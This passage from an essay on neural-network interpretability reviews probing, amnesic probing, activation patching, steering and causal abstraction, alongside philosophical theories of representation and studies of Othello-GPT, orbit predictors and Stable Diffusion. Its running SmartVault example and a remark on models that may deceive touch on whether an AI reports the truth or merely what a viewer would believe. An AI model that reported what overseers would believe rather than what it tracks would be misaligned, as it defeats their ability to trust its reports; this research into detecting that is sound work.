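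Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network exactly, which avoids the problem of blurred scans, but they can still commit what Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call the readout fallacy. Earlier researchers had trained a network to estimate a hidden quantity from two noisy signals. They then froze it and attached it to a larger network that also received a third signal. The larger network combined all three signals as well as possible, which seemed to show that the first network represented how uncertain each estimate was. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a "copycat" network that just copies the two signals to its hidden layer would let the larger network perform just as well.

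Kalburge and Lengyel propose a second test, training another probe to reconstruct the original signals. If it succeeds, the hidden layer may only have rearranged its input. In the task with two signals, the trained networks mostly kept as much of their input as the copycat did. Requiring a network to discard everything but the relevant information seems too strict for the vault's predictor, which needs many details of the image to draw the next frame. Kalburge and Lengyel also allow a weaker kind of representation, in which a linear probe can isolate the relevant information from the rest. The trained networks did not consistently show even this. When they had to estimate the sum of two hidden quantities, the gap between linear and non-linear probes was about the same before and after training.

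### The linear representation hypothesis

Many interpretability researchers assume the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent properties as directions in activation space. On this view, moving the activations along one direction might make the input seem more female, and moving them along another might make it seem more positive in tone. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count 2 new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They find that researchers have meant several different things by the term.

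According to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent every feature they use as a direction. Lee and colleagues report several counterexamples. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions and has no first or last day. A linear probe could still pick out any one day, such as Tuesday, because a straight line can separate one corner of a heptagon from the rest, if the seven days are its corners.

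The weak version says only that networks represent some features as directions. It has plenty of support, including from experiments on a network trained on a board game, but it is almost impossible to refute, because anyone can say that a failed case wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose a definition that applies to one case at a time. Fix a model, a layer, a property y, a set of inputs 𝒟 and a tolerance ε. The model linearly represents the property at that layer if there are weights W and a constant b such that

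E[loss(W h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε, averaged over inputs x from 𝒟

They treat it as a separate question whether the model's later computation uses what the probe finds.

Researchers can test claims in this form, but the definition doesn't determine content. If fakes appear in 1% of recordings, the loss counts mistakes, and ε is 0.01, the image-tracker linearly represents both "the camera shows a diamond", with no mistakes, and "a diamond is present", with mistakes in 0.5% of recordings. If fakes appear in half the recordings, it linearly represents only the first.

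Nobody has fully explained why networks represent some properties linearly and not others. In one study that Lee and colleagues describe, models represented the relation between countries and capitals linearly, but not the relation between companies and their chief executives. The difference seemed to depend on how often the paired names occurred together in the training text. The mathematical arguments for linearity apply only to a network's last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

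### Which probes survive a change of coordinates?

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a reason for using linear probes that doesn't depend on the hypothesis. A language model's last step multiplies its final activations h by a matrix to get a score for each possible next word. Suppose two models have the same number of final activations and give identical scores for every input. Under standard assumptions, Lee and Kondor prove that their activations differ only by an invertible affine map:

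h′ = Ah + b

Two models can therefore behave the same way but have different internal values. Lee and Kondor argue that a type of probe should find a property in both models or in neither.

For example, suppose D is 1 if a diamond is present and 0 otherwise, and T is the same for a fake. One network's two final activations might be D and T, and another's might be D + T and D − T. A probe that reads only one activation can detect the diamond in the first network but not in the second, because D + T is 1 whether there is only a diamond or only a fake, and D − T is 0 whether both are present or neither is. A linear probe can detect the diamond in both networks, because D is half the sum of the second network's activations.

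Lee and Kondor then prove that polynomials up to some fixed degree are the only types of probe that are both stable in this way and simple, meaning that they consist of weighted sums of a finite set of continuous functions. Linear probes have degree 1. Probes of degree 2 can also multiply pairs of activations, which is enough to decode the encrypted camera from M and K directly.

On an artificial task of the same form as the encrypted camera, linear probes scored 50.1%, which is chance, and degree-2 probes scored 100%. Lee and Kondor also tested whether probes could detect that a subject and a verb agree in number, which depends on a combination of facts about the two words. In the largest model they used for this test, a linear combination of simpler probe scores ranked an agreeing pair above a disagreeing one 75.5% of the time, and a degree-2 combination did so 95.5% of the time.

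So stability rules out many probes but doesn't favor degree 1 over degree 2. The proof also covers only the last layer, and Lee and Kondor note that the middle layers may have different symmetries.

### What the next layer can read

The best argument for linear probes is that a unit in the next layer usually begins with the same operation, w · h + b, which is a weighted sum of the activations it receives plus a constant. If a linear probe can detect the diamond, a single unit could detect it too, using the same weights. The unit could not do this with M and K from the encrypted camera until an earlier layer had computed something like B.

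This makes the choice of 𝒱 less arbitrary, because researchers can define it as the set of rules the next layer can apply instead of choosing it for convenience. That definition also fits Millikan's theory, because a consumer can respond only to information it can extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may have the advantage of revealing whether information is in a form that later stages can easily use.

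The argument has two limits. A property that no linear probe can find may still affect the output, because several layers together can compute much more than one unit. A property that is available to the next layer may also have no effect on it. Suppose a layer of the vault's predictor has one activation that tracks the diamond and another that tracks its image, but every unit in the next layer gives the first a weight of zero. A probe would find the diamond with perfect accuracy, but the predictor would make the same forecasts even if that activation were always zero.

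## What must be shown beyond decodability?

A probe can detect the diamond in activations that the rest of the network doesn't use. Researchers test how a network uses its activations by changing them while it runs and recording how the output changes. Philosophers have proposed criteria for when the results justify calling an activation a representation.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* divides a network into an upstream part, which computes the activations at some layer, and a downstream part, which turns them into an output. On her account, the activations represent a property of the input if they carry information about it, the network uses this information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as components for different theories of content,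 whether they emphasise the producer or the consumer of a representation.

A probe that accurately predicts the property on new inputs is enough to show that the activations carry information about it. To test whether the network uses that information, a researcher makes the property harder to decode from the activations and checks whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the downstream part of the network uses the activations, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for that part. The change must make every plausible and accurate probe for the property less certain, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties nearly the same.

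Removing information about a property must also make the output worse in a way that fits that property. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing information about singular and plural makes the two words equally likely, the model was probably using that information. If the model switches to "was" 99% of the time, the removal has probably interfered with tense instead.

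Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would change the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original activations misrepresented the word.

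In the toy vault, these tests cannot distinguish "there is a diamond" from "the camera shows a diamond" if the recordings contain no fakes. The labels for the two are then identical, so any probe that is accurate for one is accurate for the other, and no change could make all the diamond probes less certain while leaving the image probes as they were.

If the recordings contain fakes, we can test whether an image-tracker misrepresents the diamond. This activation is on even when there is only a fake, so correcting it means turning it off. The predictor then forecasts a bare pedestal, but the actual frame shows what looks like a diamond. Because the correction makes the forecast worse, the activation did not misrepresent the diamond by Harding's test. This result holds because the task is to forecast frames. Harding stipulates the task, so researchers can run the tests without first settling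 whether a network's states are about the world.

### Standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for something closer to a belief, namely an internal mark by which a language model distinguishes sentences it treats as true from those it treats as false. They propose four requirements, which a candidate can meet to varying degrees.

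Accuracy requires the marks to be mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Coherence requires compatible marks for logically related sentences, and the same mark for a sentence and its paraphrase. Uniformity requires that one method of reading the marks work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use requires the model's output to depend on the marks the way behavior depends on belief.

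Researchers can test a probe's accuracy only on statements whose truth is settled. Among these, truth often coincides with other properties, such as being both true and easy to check online, so a probe can score well by detecting one of those instead. Some probes that seemed to detect truth did much worse when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences. Coherence is easier to test because researchers don't need to know the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that considers this 70% likely should consider an odd number 30% likely. However, a probe that detects what most Westerners believe can also produce fairly coherent labels.

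The human simulator from the SmartVault would also do well on the first three requirements, because a viewer's beliefs are accurate in easy cases, are usually coherent, and cover every subject the viewer can understand. The use requirement looks more likely to exclude the simulator, though it could fail too. Forecasting frames does not obviously require working out a viewer's opinion, but that opinion depends on the image, which the predictor must use. If the same activations carry both, removing the opinion will damage the forecasts.

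Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate how to test whether a model uses a representation by imagining that we push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, it was probably using the activation as a belief. They admit that most cases are harder, because we don't know what else determines the output. For example, the model may be trying to inform someone or to deceive them, and true beliefs help equally with both.

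### Does a representation have to be able to misrepresent?

Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's third criterion redundant for their purposes, since a model that marks sentences as true can mark the wrong ones. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) rejects it for a different reason. Yetman proposes four conditions, none of which involves error, that are meant to be jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, exploiting it enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior.

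Representations are required to be able to misrepresent because correct ones should explain success and incorrect ones should explain failure. Yetman replies with the example of a map of Toronto. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while one who drives only on highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about every other road. So we can't explain a driver's success or failure by the map's accuracy without also knowing how the driver uses it.

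Yetman also objects to making representation relative to a task. A map of Toronto explains how its owner can get between any two points in the city, and we would lose this general explanation if the map represented the streets only relative to a particular journey.

The examples show that accuracy is only part of an explanation. But the highway driver's map is still wrong about the side streets, and the driver will discover this on leaving the highway. The vault's owner needs to know about this kind of error, which has no effect until someone relies on the representation in a new way. Yetman's conditions also depend on what counts as behavior related to a feature. Drawing a diamond in a frame is related both to diamonds and to images of diamonds, so an activation that enables it could meet the conditions for representing either. Yetman accepts this limit and stays neutral on whether language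 models represent only text or the wider world.

Baker and colleagues sort concepts of representation into three levels without treating the higher ones as better. At Level 1, a representation need only carry information. At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or be in a format the system could use. The signals leaving the retina carry useful information about which object someone is looking at, but the brain must process them much further before it can easily use that information. The texture of a maze's walls may be easy to read from a rat's brain but of no use in finding the way out. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state. For example, neuroscientists have changed a monkey's judgments about which way dots are moving by intervening on a brain area that responds to motion.

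| Requirement | Harding | Herrmann and Levinstein | Yetman | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state carries information | information | accuracy | information | Level 1 |
| The system could use it | built into the choice of probes | not separate | exploitability | Level 2 |
| The system does use it | use | use | behavior and role | Level 3 |
| The state can be wrong | misrepresentation | follows from marking truth | not required | possible from Level 2 |
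| Related states agree | not required | coherence and uniformity | not required | not required |

An activation that tracked the diamond but had no effect on the forecasts could be a representation at Level 2 but not at Level 3. Baker and colleagues also point out that evidence of use may not settle what a state represents, as in the long dispute over the frog's prey-catching state.

### Removing a property

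Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by deleting information from BERT's activations. If w is the list of weights in a linear probe and h the list of activations, one can remove the direction the probe relies on by calculating

h′ = h − [(w · h)/(w · w)] w

After this change, w · h′ = 0, so the probe gives the same answer for every input. Other directions may still carry the property, so the procedure trains a new probe on h′ and removes its direction too. It repeats this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

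Elazar and colleagues then let BERT predict words from the altered activations. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives some of their results for predicting hidden words, the task BERT was trained on.

| Property removed | Probe's accuracy before removal | Word accuracy before | After removing random directions | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
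| part of speech (12 types) | 84.4% | 57.0% | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| names of people, places and so on | 90.7% | 57.7% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| whether a phrase starts here | 85.5% | 57.7% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| grammatical link to another word | 71.2% | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Probes could read parts of speech and the starts of phrases about equally accurately, but removing information about parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 23.7 percentage points, while removing information about the starts of phrases lowered it by only 0.8. The result in the last row is not evidence about grammatical links in particular, because the procedure removed so many directions that no information was left.

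If removing a property has only a small effect, the network may still use that property. Yetman compares this to a house set on fire by burning grease and lightning at the same moment, where preventing only one would not have saved it. Similarly, a network can have two activations that each lead to the same output, and researchers may have to remove both to see a difference. The procedure also removes only what linear probes can find. It would leave the information about the diamond in the encrypted camera's message and key, and later layers could still compute it from them.

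Removing one property can remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the true labels for the removed property and retrained its final step. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the damage. In the toy vault, with fakes present half the time, removing the image-tracker would leave a forecaster that has no other clues with 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether the frame will show a diamond. A label for whether a diamond is present would reduce this to 0.5 bits, while a label for whether the camera shows one would reduce it to zero. The forecaster would therefore have lost information about the image and not just about the diamond. Without fakes, either label would restore the forecast completely, so the check could not distinguish these losses.

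### Steering along a direction

Researchers can also add to an activation pattern instead of removing it. Yetman describes an experiment in which researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of simpler patterns, and one of these was active for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held this pattern at an artificially high level, the model mentioned the bridge where it normally would not, and identified itself as the bridge. Strengthening a pattern for brain sciences changed the model's answer about the most interesting science from physics to neuroscience.

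This is good evidence that later layers can respond to these patterns in ways that fit their labels. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because the artificial levels may be far outside the range ordinary text produces. The experiment also doesn't show whether the first pattern is about the bridge or about text that mentions it, since either could make a model write about the bridge.

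### Swapping activations between inputs

Activation patching avoids invented values by copying activations from one run of the network to another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt and stores one component's activations, then substitutes them while running the model on the second. If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component probably helps retrieve the locations of landmarks.

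In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) used this method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that had to continue a film review with a word such as "great" or "terrible". Each pair of reviews, one positive and one negative, differed only in an adjective and a verb. Copying all the activations at an early layer changed the model's preference as much as replacing the whole review. Copying the activations for either word alone had about half the effect, so the model was drawing on both words.

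Researchers often want to locate a property more precisely than this, so they use training to find a direction in activation space and copy only the part of the activations that lies along it. If v is a direction of length 1, the activations h become

h′ = h + [(v · h_source) − (v · h)] v

where h_source comes from the other input. A method called distributed alignment search learns v by adjusting it until the copied part produces the desired output.

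In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiment, copying activations along one learned direction just before the output changed the model's preference three times as much as copying all the activations, even though the full set includes that part. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the activations must push the preference back by about twice the total effect. A training objective that always rewards a larger change will favor such a direction even if it doesn't isolate the property any better. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

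### Edits that use dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues describe a more serious way a learned direction can mislead. In their small example, a network copies a number x to its output through three activations: H1 = x, H2 = 0 and H3 = x. The output is 2 × H2 + H3, so H1 has no effect, and H2 could affect the output but is always zero. The table shows two edits that make the network respond to the input 1 as if it were 5.

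| Case | H1 | H2 | H3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| input 1, with H3 copied from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| input 1, with a direction combining H1 and H2 copied from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The edit in the last row uses the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. H1 differs between the two inputs, and the edit copies this difference but spreads it over both H1 and H2. This turns on H2, which changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call H2 a dormant pathway. A researcher who saw only the outputs might conclude that the network stores x along this direction, although the network normally relies on H3.

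Makelov and colleagues also found evidence of this in GPT-2, an older language model. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives something to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". They learned a direction in one layer that seemed to encode which name came first, although earlier researchers had concluded that this layer contributes very little to the task.

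In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such cases illusions. Makelov and colleagues' test compares editing along a whole direction with editing along only the part of it that can affect the next step. In the small network, the obviously correct direction, H3, fails this test because the restricted edit raises the output to only 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues also note that the GPT-2 edits in layers of this kind produced the intended name at most 4.2% of the time, while the model normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They interpret the low success rate as a failure to find any structure.

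The reply shows that the test is too strict, but it doesn't remove the problem in the table's last row. H2 is zero for every input, so nothing it did can explain why training kept the network as it is. On a theory that bases functions on past usefulness, an edit that works through H2 reveals nothing about content. Comparing the edit with a complete swap would not expose the problem here, since both change the output by 4. Researchers would have to check whether the edited activations resemble any that occur in normal use.

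### Matching a network to a simpler causal model

Causal abstraction compares a network with a small causal model whose variables and rules a person can write down. Researchers choose which activations correspond to each variable. They then change a variable in the model, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the outputs match. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions for which the outputs match.

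One task gives a network two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A simple causal model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second. Suppose both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". If we replace the first variable with its value from an input where the first pair doesn't match, the answer should become "no". Wu and colleagues describe earlier research that found a small network carried out this computation exactly, but only along directions that combined several activations. Another study examined how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task and found an accuracy of around 85%, even on unfamiliar kinds of input.

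*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies Harding's criteria to the same task. If the objects are faces, one variable might carry the information that two faces have the same expression, which the network uses to reach its answer. If the variable's activations indicate a match when the expressions differ, it is natural to call this a misrepresentation, which may help explain a wrong answer.

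Whether a network matches an algorithm depends on which correspondences we allow between its activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the correspondence can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The assumptions include that different inputs produce different activations and that suitable activations can produce every output. Roughly, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activations and compute what the algorithm would output after a change to its variables. It can then select new activations that produce that output, so the map itself performs the computation that the researcher was looking for in the network.

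Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. With flexible maps, they reached 100% accuracy on language models that have random weights and can't do the task. On most teleosemantic theories, such a model has no content, so a perfect match isn't enough for representation.

The proof does not apply if only linear maps are allowed, but some networks may encode variables in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. They found, however, that simpler maps were enough as training progressed. This suggests comparing a trained network with an untrained one using maps of the same complexity, much as researchers do with probes.

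### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

Researchers can label an activation by finding the inputs that excite it most or by changing it and observing the effect on the output. The first method resembles Neander's theory, in which a representation's content depends on what its producer responds to, and the second resembles Millikan's, in which content depends on what the consumer does.

Suppose an activation in the SmartVault's predictor comes on when a plan includes hanging a picture in front of the camera, and turning it on makes the predictor draw a diamond. Its label would be "someone is hanging a picture" if we went by what activates it and "draw a diamond" if we went by its effect. Both labels could accurately describe different parts of the same process.

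Labelling a neuron by its inputs or its outputs does not directly give the content that the corresponding theory would assign. Makelov and colleagues mention earlier work in which labels based on the inputs that most excite a neuron conflicted from one dataset to another. On Neander's theory, content depends on what the producer was selected for responding to, so changing the test data should not affect it. For labels based on outputs, Millikan's theory would have us replace "draw a diamond" with the condition that makes this drawing succeed, namely that the coming frame will show a diamond.

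### Can an intervention separate the diamond from its image?

We cannot determine whether the activation represents "there is a diamond" or "the camera shows a diamond" by changing it if we would expect the same effects on the output either way. The single-frame predictor draws a diamond when we turn the activation on and a bare pedestal when we turn it off, and we would expect both results whichever content the activation has. Better tools for editing activations would not help, because the expected result of every edit is the same for both contents.

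Interventions are more useful when the effects differ. In the two-frame vault, a thief removes any fake from its pedestal before the second frame. Suppose we run the predictor on a room with only a fake, but copy in the value of one activation from a run on a room with a diamond. If the forecast for the second frame changes from a bare pedestal to a diamond and the forecast for the first stays the same, the activation doesn't just encode how the first frame will look. But it could still be about either the diamond or the second frame.

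Causal abstraction has the same limit. One causal model of this vault has the variables "diamond", which determines the second frame, and "fake", which affects only the first. Renaming them "something bright that stays" and "something bright that soon goes" doesn't change the model's rules. A network that perfectly matches the original model also perfectly matches the renamed one, because the comparison doesn't use the names.

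A network with more varied outputs would give us more to test. Suppose the predictor also forecasts the reading of a scale under the pedestal. If turning on one activation changes both the drawing and the forecast weight, a label that mentions only the camera leaves out part of the activation's effect. Someone could still propose that the activation represents "the camera and the scale will give the readings a diamond would give", which fits every forecast.

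The difference between the contents is clearer if the activation is used by a planner that earns rewards only for real diamonds. When there is only a fake, turning off this image-tracking activation spoils the forecast of the frame but stops the planner from accepting a plan that loses the diamond. By Harding's test, the activation then misrepresents the diamond relative to the planner's task but not the forecaster's.

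## What have experiments found inside trained networks?

To test what an activation tracks, researchers need a complete record of the world the network was predicting. Board games and simulators provide this record, so much of the best evidence about networks trained only to predict comes from small artificial worlds.

### A board behind a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the mover's color, and the trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) turned 20 million random legal games into lists of the squares played and trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next square. The model never received the rules, the disc colors or a picture of the board.

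Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without the games that began on C5, one of the four possible openings. That copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time, so memorized games can't explain the result.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than about 27% for a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% for random weights.

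To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until a probe's output showed that one disc had changed color. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

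Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the board was linearly decodable after all when described from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about up to 99.6% of squares, compared with only 75% for probes for "black", "white" and "empty". A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so working out its color means combining its owner with whose turn it is. A weighted sum can't do this, just as it couldn't combine the encrypted camera's message with its key. Using the new description, the researchers could also edit the board by adding a vector to the activations, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

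Some of the probes' accuracy is easy to achieve, because the list of moves shows who first played on each square. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the linear probe with a baseline that ignores all flips. The probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on the game and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

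If an activation represents whatever it shares the most information with, the board still can't be singled out as its content, because the list of moves always shares at least as much. Harding's criteria favor the board, because the activations carry information about it, the network uses this information, and a wrong value leads to the wrong moves. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, content depends on why the later layers succeed. A fairly direct explanation is that these layers predict legal moves because the squares hold the discs that the activations indicate. The edits to impossible boards strengthen this explanation, because no legal list of moves leads to those boards, so a match between an activation and a list can't explain why the network's predictions are correct there.

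However, Othello has no equivalent of the fake picture in the vault. The moves determine the board, so they can never be misleading about it. The random games had no physical board, only a variable in the program that generated them. Othello-GPT is therefore good evidence that a predictor can represent something that never appears in its input, but it does not show what happens when the input is misleading.

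### How much of the board does prediction need?

Nanda and colleagues noticed that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. By then most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough to find them. Yet edits to the network's internal representation of the board still worked in these late positions, with an average error of 0.112, so the network seems to use more than one method at once.

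Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took a network trained to predict Othello moves and trained it further to output the whole board. Its boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on them frequently matched those on the real board. They concluded that such models often recover only "enough of" the board to determine the next moves. Similarly, the single-frame predictor needs information about what the camera will show, but not about what causes it.

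Even so, probes can often read squares that have no effect on the next move. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, investigated why training produces this information. They distinguished three ways in which a correction to the weights can shape an activation:

- The activation affects the next prediction (direct learning).
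- Later positions in the list draw on the activation for their own predictions (pre-caching).
- The same weights operate at every position, so corrections made for other positions also change it (circuit sharing).

Rofin and colleagues repeated a training run exactly and measured how far each kind of correction moved the network toward its final representation of each square. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for these measurements, and larger numbers mean more influence.

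| Source of the correction | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

This is close to the evidence a teleosemantic theory requires, because it concerns why training produced a state and not just what the state correlates with. For squares that don't affect the next move, direct learning had no clear influence, while the other two did. The activations for these squares could therefore have the function of tracking the board for later moves, much as an activation in the two-frame vault tracks the diamond for the second frame. But the measurement adds up every training step, so it doesn't separate the steps that first created a representation from those that preserved it. A theory that bases functions on past usefulness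 would need that distinction.

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) instead changed the rules of the game, training the same kind of network on four versions of Othello. In two versions, a player could place a disc next to any disc of their own color. In two, trapped discs never changed color. For each version, they measured how well a linear probe could read the board, on a scale where 0 is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state of a square and 1 is perfect accuracy. They also tried two ways of editing the network's representation of the board. One moved the activations along the probe's directions. The other, the inverse map, used a second network to convert the desired board into a complete new set of activations at one layer. An editing score of +1 means the network's predictions matched the edited board, and −1 means they still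 matched the original.

| Version of Othello | Probe's score | Edit along the probe's directions | Edit with the inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard rules | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| easier placement, discs flip | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| easier placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

The probe was most accurate on the last version of the game, where editing failed completely. Under those rules, every game fills in the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its color. A probe can then read the colors perfectly even from a network with random weights, and the trained network never needs to represent color separately. On a covariation theory, there is at least as much reason to say that the last network represents the colors as that the first does. A theory that bases content on how the rest of the network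 uses a variable would treat the two networks very differently.

A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because there may be a better way to make the change. In the version with easier placement and no flips, Brodjian and colleagues fitted the inverse map to a single point in the game, and it scored +0.86.

Another 2026 experiment shows that activations can correlate with something without having the function of detecting it. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) gave Othello-GPT illegal moves and found that linear probes could tell them from legal ones and identify which rule a move had broken. The distance the activations moved between one turn and the next also helped to distinguish them, ranking an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. Cao and colleagues left it to later work to test whether these signals affect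 the network's output. On a covariation theory, the activations might represent that a move is illegal. But all the training games were legal, so training can't have kept any activation because it detected illegal moves. On most teleosemantic theories, the signal would therefore be a by-product, like the marks on the metal case of Flint's computer.

### Orbits without forces

Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They wanted to know whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, in which the sun's pull on a planet is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

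Vafa and colleagues tested how the network generalized from a small amount of new training. They trained it to output the force on each planet, giving it the true values for 1% of the points on orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's outputs. The program found a different formula for each sample of systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and left out distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law.

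This method resembles Buckner's theory, in which a representation's content depends on future learning. If a network produces nonsense after a little training on forces, it probably had no representation that was already coming to indicate force. But Buckner has in mind an animal learning from its own prediction errors, while Vafa and colleagues supplied labels for a new task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that the result depends partly on the network's setup. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated words, so it had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise to the past positions during training, and varied how many of those positions the network could use.

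In a network given only the last two positions, linear probes could read the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect). In a network given 100 positions, they read the force less well (about 0.9) but could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (about 0.998). This second network also made better forecasts. Liu and colleagues compare it to the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who described the planets' paths as ellipses before Newton explained them by a force.

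We can see why a short history favors force by writing down an approximate rule for the next position. If r is the planet's position relative to the sun and Δt is the time between observations, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² a(t), where a(t) = −r(t)/|r(t)|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it toward the sun. A network given only two positions can use this rule directly, while one given a hundred can fit a curve to them and extend it.

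These probes show what information the networks carry, but not whether the networks use it. If they do, Shea's theory would probably assign the networks different contents, because different correlations explain their success. A network that doesn't represent force could still represent the world, since the shape of an orbit is a fact about the planet. However, an ellipse also summarizes the positions in the network's past and future inputs, so it doesn't go much beyond the observations.

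The evidence about force narrows down the content further but doesn't quite settle it. Liu and colleagues used the same sun for every orbit, so the acceleration was always the same function of position. An activation that matches −r/|r|³ could be about the sun's pull or just about that function. If the simulations had included suns of different masses, the pull at a given position would have varied while the function stayed the same.

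### Depth in pictures

The vault's predictor works with images, and researchers have found similar structure in networks that produce images. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. The model had learned from images and captions, without explicit information about depth.

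Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict which parts of the finished picture belonged to the main object and how far away each part would look. At the last of 15 steps, the probe's outline of the object scored 0.85 for overlap with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. The best score from a network with random weights was 0.30. The score had already reached 0.84 by the fifth step, when the picture still looked extremely noisy to a person.

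They then changed the activations during the first five steps so that the probe's output placed the object somewhere else. In the new pictures, the object's outline typically scored 0.69 for how well it matched the requested one, compared with 0.46 without the change. Changing the activations to alter the probe's depth map also changed how deep the scene looked.

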